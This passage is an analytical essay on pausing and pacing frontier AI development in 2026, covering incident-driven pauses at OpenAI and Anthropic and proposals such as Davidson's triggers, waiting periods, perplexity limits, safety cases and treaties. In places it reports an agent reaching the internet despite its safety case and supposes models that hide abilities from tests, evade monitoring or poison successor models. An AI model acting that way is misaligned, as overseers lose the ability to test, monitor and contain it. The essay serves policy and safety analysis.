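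| What stopped in 2026 | Cause | Length | Did a written threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs with code or internet tools | Hugging Face break-in | Varied by task | No |
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | Possible Critical rating | Much of it still paused after 11 days | Largely |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models for release | Both | Two weeks | In part |
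| Anthropic: some training of unreleased models | Two incidents | Several weeks | No |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent reached the internet | Up to 11 days | No |

The companies' written policies were a poor guide to when they would pause. Only the restrictions on Astra look much like the result of an if-then commitment. Incidents caused most of the other pauses, probably because a real break-in is harder to dispute than a test score.

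Incidents also had some effect on politics. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that lawmakers stepped up their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. President Trump had just agreed with China's leader to share information about AI dangers, but he told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

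The pauses don't refute Karnofsky's prediction, because they were short. OpenAI needed days or weeks to isolate its systems and close a gap in a filter, whereas Karnofsky thought protection against state attackers might require stopping for years. The two leading companies also paused at around the same time, so each lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone.

Waiting for incidents before deciding to stop is dangerous because it works only if the first serious one is mild enough to recover from. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive about the August pause. She argued that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard,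 however long that takes. OpenAI's September pause partly fits her description, because the company made resuming conditional on fixing the gap and retesting the system. But it set those conditions only after its safeguards had failed, and it decided for itself when it had met them.

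## Proposals for commitments that survive sudden progress

A commitment would depend less on gradual progress if it required a pause in response to weaker evidence or slowed development before any test came back positive. Researchers and company leaders have proposed both, along with treaties that would bind governments. Most of these designs relax at least one of the four conditions, but they all require people to act, and some require more of people than the 2023 policies did.

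### Davidson's two triggers

Tom Davidson proposed the most specific redesign in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Forethought, March 2025), which he described as a rough research note. The redesign concerns software progress, meaning improvements that get more out of the same chips, such as better training algorithms, prompts or tools.

Davidson's danger level is AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2023. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability had been halving every year, it would now halve every four months, so after a year the company would need only an eighth as much. Davidson compared this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without any more chips. The company would be starting from much more worrying AI than GPT-3.5, though, because he thought AI would probably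 have to automate more than three-quarters of AI research tasks to speed up progress this much.

Under the first trigger, the company would measure its software progress every two months. It would pause if it had made what used to be three years' worth of progress in 18 months or less and AI was a plausible cause. Davidson chose such a long period so that a few lucky months would not set off the trigger. If AI was very likely the cause, a year's worth of progress in six months would be enough.

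Davidson acknowledged that this works only if research speeds up fairly gradually. The table gives three invented cases in which the pace of research rises from normal to three times normal and then stays there.

| How the pace rises | Three years' progress in 18 months | One year's progress in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over three years | 9 months before the danger level | 15 months before |
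| Evenly over one year | 3 months after | 3 months before |
| All at once | 9 months after | 3 months after |

In the last case, the company must work at triple the usual pace for nine months before its total over 18 months reaches three years' worth of ordinary progress. During those nine months, it makes 27 months' worth of ordinary progress with a dangerous model. Waiting for the next measurement could add up to two months.

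Davidson's second trigger is meant for sudden changes like this. The company would test each new model on AI research tasks easy enough that a model capable of tripling the pace of research would be very unlikely to fail. The test doesn't have to measure how much the model would speed up research. For example, the company might choose ten tasks and argue that a model that can't do five of them on its own won't greatly accelerate progress, though it might still raise the pace by half.

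Davidson's proposal resembles the quick biology tests of 2024, except that the company would have to act on a pass. If a model went from incapable to dangerous in one step, it would pass the easy test as well as any harder one, and the company would pause before using it. A jump in ability therefore matters much less. But the company has to run the test before its staff use the model for research, and a model that deliberately hid its abilities could fail an easy test as readily as a hard one.

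### What the false alarms would cost

A test that catches every dangerous model will also catch many harmless ones. If the company believed the test had caught a harmless model, Davidson would have it stay paused while a few employees used the model in a randomised trial of their productivity. If the company then decided to continue, it would review that decision every month for six months and choose a new test or trial that could trigger another pause.

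If each investigation took three weeks and a new model passed the latest test every three months, the company would be paused for almost a quarter of the time, possibly without ever having a dangerous model. It could replace the test with a harder one, but each replacement must still be easy enough that any dangerous model would pass. The trials might also be inconclusive. With 153 participants, Hong and colleagues could easily have missed a doubling of novices' success, and a company that limits access to a few employees would have far fewer participants.

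By 2026 the second trigger would probably have been met at several companies. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August that AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Google DeepMind's models wrote most of its production code, yet in October the company saw no significant speed-up. If its models had passed an easy test, the pass would have been a false alarm by the company's own account.

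At Anthropic the alarm would have been harder to dismiss. METR estimated that the company's overall progress was about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. By Anthropic's estimates for 2018 to 2024, computation provided about 40 percent of the growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale) and software the other 60 percent. If computation still contributes the same amount, software progress has to be about 2.7 times as fast for the total to double:

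(2 − 0.4) / 0.6 ≈ 2.7.

That is well above Davidson's pause level and close to his danger level. The figure is rough because METR used a different measure and a later baseline than Davidson proposed. At the low end of METR's plausible range, where overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, the same calculation gives 1.5, which is below the pause level.

A company could resume, or avoid pausing at all, if it had the right protections. Davidson asked for security that would keep out both well-resourced states and the company's own best AIs. The company would also need enough control over its AI systems to stop a misaligned one from "poisoning" the development process and making later models share its aims. An outside organisation would have to approve any decision to improve the company's AI rapidly.

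Karnofsky thought that protection against state attackers might require stopping for years, so a pause triggered by an easy test could be very long. Davidson's design depends less on how gradual progress is, but it relies on developers keeping a promise much like the one Anthropic dropped in 2026, and they would have to act on it earlier.

### Speed limits

The protections Davidson sketched included a limit on speed. A company would work out how fast it could improve its AI while its safety procedures kept up, then promise not to go faster. For example, if its buffer lasts six months at the ordinary pace and it needs five months to test models and build safeguards, its limit would be 1.2 times the ordinary pace.

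Such a limit makes the company responsible for bringing about the second of the four conditions. Davidson thought the limit would also help with dangers the company wasn't testing for, since staff would have longer to explore each model. Whistleblowers would have more time to speak up if the company ignored its policy.

A credible limit might also reassure rivals. At present, a company can roughly estimate how many chips a competitor has, and so rule out that the competitor is pulling far ahead. If software alone could drive very rapid progress, chip counts would no longer rule this out, and each company might rush because it feared the others were rushing.

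But a company could break Davidson's speed limit if keeping it would mean falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, and it could also write a new policy with a higher limit. The first exception resembles the clause that Campos criticized in 2023. Companies would be most tempted to raise the limit when it was starting to slow them down.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), came to a similar view in September 2026. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He had decided that investing in safety was no longer enough, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since about the summer. The GovAI paper, published later that month, also recommended limiting how fast AI's abilities grow. Its many contributors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's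 Jack Clark, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

### The measures of November 2026

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include a speed limit and broader rules on pacing. It also described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay, which Amodei called very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

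The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated a much smaller effect on the danger. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postponed dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model, although the group thought this was slightly too low. Anthropic continued its research during the six weeks, so it can use whatever it has learned when the training run begins.

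Both assessments can be right. A six-week delay may hurt a company's business considerably while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. The delay may also be useful if Anthropic needed the time to put security for the weights in place before the new model existed. That gives the company time to build safeguards before they are needed, which OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyberattack ability failed to do. But six weeks does little for safeguards that would take years to build.

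Under Anthropic's other measure, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. He presented it as a way to separate ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from a future in which each AI builds the next without people taking part in the work or even understanding it.

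If each new model helps to build its successor, and the company can't start on the successor until a wait is over, the wait has more effect as this feedback loop gets faster.

| Time to build each model | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 240 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 90 days |
| 7 days | 21 days | 67 days |

The 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, even if building each one took no time. This limit would apply whether or not a company noticed a speed-up, so a wait is useful against sudden acceleration. In practice the effect would be smaller than in the table, because researchers can keep working with the previous model.

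Lifland reports that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, provided the company kept it up throughout takeoff. These estimates are uncertain and come from one model, but they suggest that the 14-day wait could matter more than Anthropic's six-week training delay, because the wait would apply repeatedly.

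The 14-day wait allows some time for testing, but not much. Anthropic had earlier aimed to complete a full round of tests in about a month, and OpenAI took 25 days to get from its first warning about Astra to a confirmed Critical rating. A 60-day wait would have been long enough for either.

A waiting period also leaves some of the original assumptions in place. It limits how often new models can contribute to research, but not how much more dangerous one model can be than the last. Someone still has to decide which models count as advancing the frontier, and a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait applies to all of these improvements. If tests during the wait don't reveal that a model is dangerous, the company will still start using it two weeks later.

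The time needed depends on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress. That is much longer than America's lead over China, so he expects it to require an international agreement. The November measures make sense as first steps on either view, but someone who agrees with Lifland has no reason to expect them to be enough.

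### Limits based on perplexity

On the day Amodei's essay was published, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal. As *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes it, companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and at each limit they would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The limits would change as people became more confident in AI safety and more capable themselves. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it has not said where the first limit should be or what would count as passing it.

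This is still an if-then commitment, since reaching a limit triggers a demand for safeguards. The new features are that companies would share the limits and that perplexity would be one of the main measures. Pachocki (2026) had proposed this eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model's prediction of the next piece of text is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. It equals *e* raised to the power of the loss (when loss uses natural logarithms), so a loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4.

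A limit on perplexity has an advantage when progress is sudden, because a developer can measure perplexity during pretraining and stop when the model reaches the limit, without waiting to test a finished model. If a new method made training much more efficient, perplexity would fall faster and the model would reach the limit sooner. A limit on computing power alone would not adjust for the gain in efficiency. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) favoured perplexity over computing power for that reason, though he wasn't sure it was exactly the right measure.

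Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss reflects only pretraining and misses the gains from later reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

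Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the limit. They might change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse, at almost no cost and without making the model any weaker. His third is that companies unable to do more pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

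The first objection seems the most damaging. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore hardly have slowed OpenAI for most of that period, although its models became far more useful. He also notes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies because they divide text into pieces differently and use different training data.

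Other data suggest that capping perplexity would slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models with publicly available weights that had the same perplexity before their later training. Their overall scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95 percent interval: 35 to 75 percent). If the same applied to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. A company already moving at double its old pace would then return to about that old pace. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would carry over, especially if the cap pushed companies to improve their later training faster.

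Yudkowsky's 2021 objection to smooth trends applies to perplexity too. Commenting on OpenAI's graph, he wrote that no one on Earth had predicted where particular abilities would fall on it. A perplexity limit doesn't depend on a test for each danger, but whoever sets it has to guess how low perplexity can safely go.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would therefore track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed reporting how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. These additions would make the limits harder to avoid, but they would also bring back the difficulties of testing. For example, a model able to evade monitoring might hide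 that ability from its testers.

### Proof before training

Every design so far lets a company proceed until something triggers a stop. A safety case reverses this by requiring the company to show that a system is safe enough before it proceeds, which is closer to what pause campaigners wanted in 2023. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used such cases to argue that a system is safe enough to put into use. For AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop (including training and fine-tuning) as well as to deploy.

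Anthropic's results in what Karnofsky called the grey zone were too weak to persuade anyone to stop. If a safety case were required, work couldn't start or continue without a good argument that it was safe, so nobody would have to detect the danger in time.

The argument a developer has to make depends on the system. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses four kinds. A developer can argue that the AI is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, or that control measures would prevent one. For more capable systems, the developer might argue that the AI is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or eventually rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

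An argument from inability is close to an ordinary capability threshold. It depends on tests, but before a training run there is no finished model to test, so the developer has to predict what the run will produce. A jump in ability could make the argument false partway through the run. An argument from control can still hold after a jump if the containment is strong enough for a model much more capable than anyone expects. Anyone making an argument from trustworthiness has to answer Soares's objection that good behaviour at one level of ability is weak evidence of good behaviour at the next.

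During the September 2026 pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of ability.

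OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November the company required a review before a model moved from research to use by its staff, and another before release. During research, the main protection is keeping models in isolated environments. A central system can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These protections suit sudden progress better than a test every few months, because the isolation should be in place before anyone knows how capable the model is.

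The incident that led to the September pause also shows how a safety case can fail, since OpenAI's safety case had wrongly assumed that the model couldn't get online. If a safety case depends on five independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77 percent. Developers can add backup protections so that the safety case holds even if some claims are false, but a sufficiently capable model might defeat several protections in the same way.

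Someone also has to decide whether the argument is good enough. If the company decides, it has the same reasons to accept a weak argument as Anthropic had to conclude that its models were below a threshold. Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training as well as releases if the risk is unacceptable. Lifland supports this because he doesn't trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work in the public interest, but he thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak.

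To pace AI development, he prefers a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research. An inspector could enforce it without deciding whether any model was safe. The cap would also slow research whether progress came in small steps or large ones. But it would constrain companies less if software improved so fast that they could do much more with the same chips, the case that worried Davidson.

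Another possibility is to base the rule on how a company uses its AI. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A rule about configurations might, for instance, treat an AI that suggests experiments to a researcher differently from one that designs, trains and approves its successor. An inspector could check for the second arrangement without measuring the AI's intelligence.

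A line of this kind would hold up fairly well if AI ability jumped, since a company would need the safeguards before it handed over the work to AI. It would be less useful if people stayed formally in charge but approved results they couldn't follow, like the loan officer who signs 200 recommendations a day. It would also do nothing about a jump that human researchers produced themselves.

### Conditional treaties and immediate halts

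All these designs are weaker if only one company adopts them. Otto (2024), in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)*, proposes that governments make the if-then commitment instead. Under the treaty his group, the Existential Risk Observatory, put forward, countries including at least the United States and China would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Each country would then have an interest in checking that the others complied.

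Public AI safety institutes would decide when AI was too close to a loss of control. Narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling or drug discovery, could continue. More general systems could also continue if the developer showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below about 0.002 percent a year, which Otto says is the accepted level for nuclear reactors.

That is one chance in 50,000 a year. Showing from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk is this low would take about 150,000 years of failure-free operation by similar systems. A developer would need a theoretical argument instead, and nobody has one for advanced AI. So the treaty starts as a conditional commitment but might amount to an indefinite halt for general AI once the institutes decided that the danger was near.

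Otto worried that another breakthrough like the transformer might lead to human-level general AI after a few months of training, so he thought the rules had to be ready beforehand. This would avoid negotiating a treaty in the middle of a crisis, but it would not give the institutes more time to recognise the breakthrough. The UK's institute has since needed five months to build a single cyber test. One reader complained that Otto had left others to work out the crucial detail, the point at which to stop, and Otto agreed that it was still open.

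The conditional treaty would therefore lose the support of many people who expect a jump, because they have little reason to think anyone would trigger it in time. It could keep the support of optimists who doubt that AI will ever come close to escaping control, since they would expect the treaty to burden them little. But it would lose the support of those who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, object to restricting AI development based on risk estimates they consider unreliable.

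An immediate halt needs no trigger. The campaign group PauseAI has proposed a treaty to pause AI development worldwide, and the AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. Lifland says that the pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal to slow down. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

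Because everything stops at once, it doesn't matter whether the next model would have been a small step or a leap, or whether any test would have revealed the danger. Those questions matter again when governments decide whether to restart. The aim in Lifland's plan is to wait until people know with high confidence how to build such AI safely, which requires some way of judging whether they do.

A halt would lose the support of nearly everyone who thinks the danger is small or distant, since they would give up AI's benefits now without evidence that they needed to. It would also lose some people who take the danger seriously. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, which is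 a conditional promise like an if-then commitment but has no test or threshold.

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause the development of new frontier models, or at least slow it down. Amodei's later position is closer to a slowdown.

Either treaty would also need a way to catch cheating. Governments can count large stocks of chips, but Davidson notes that advances in algorithms and data are hard to measure and control. GovAI recommends developing verification tools before anyone needs them. A conditional treaty would need those tools by the time AI reached the trigger, while an immediate halt would need them now, unless governments relied on weaker checks at first.

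The table summarises what each proposal needs from the four conditions.

| Proposal | No jump over the buffer | A slow enough pace | Tests that show the danger | People who act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: pause at double pace | Needed | Needed until the pause | A reliable measure of pace | Needed |
| Davidson: easy research test | Largely avoided | Needed only until the test | One that dangerous models can't fail | Needed, even after false alarms |
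| Waiting period | Needed | Helps to create it | Needed during the wait | Needed |
| Perplexity limits | Avoided only for jumps that show up in loss | Helps to create it | Loss must track danger | Needed from all leading companies |
| Safety case before training | Avoided if containment holds | Not needed while work is stopped | A sound argument instead | Needed, with an honest judge |
| Conditional treaty | Needed | Needed until the halt | Needed | Needed from governments |
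| Immediate halt | Not needed | Not needed | Needed only to restart | Needed at once, from governments |
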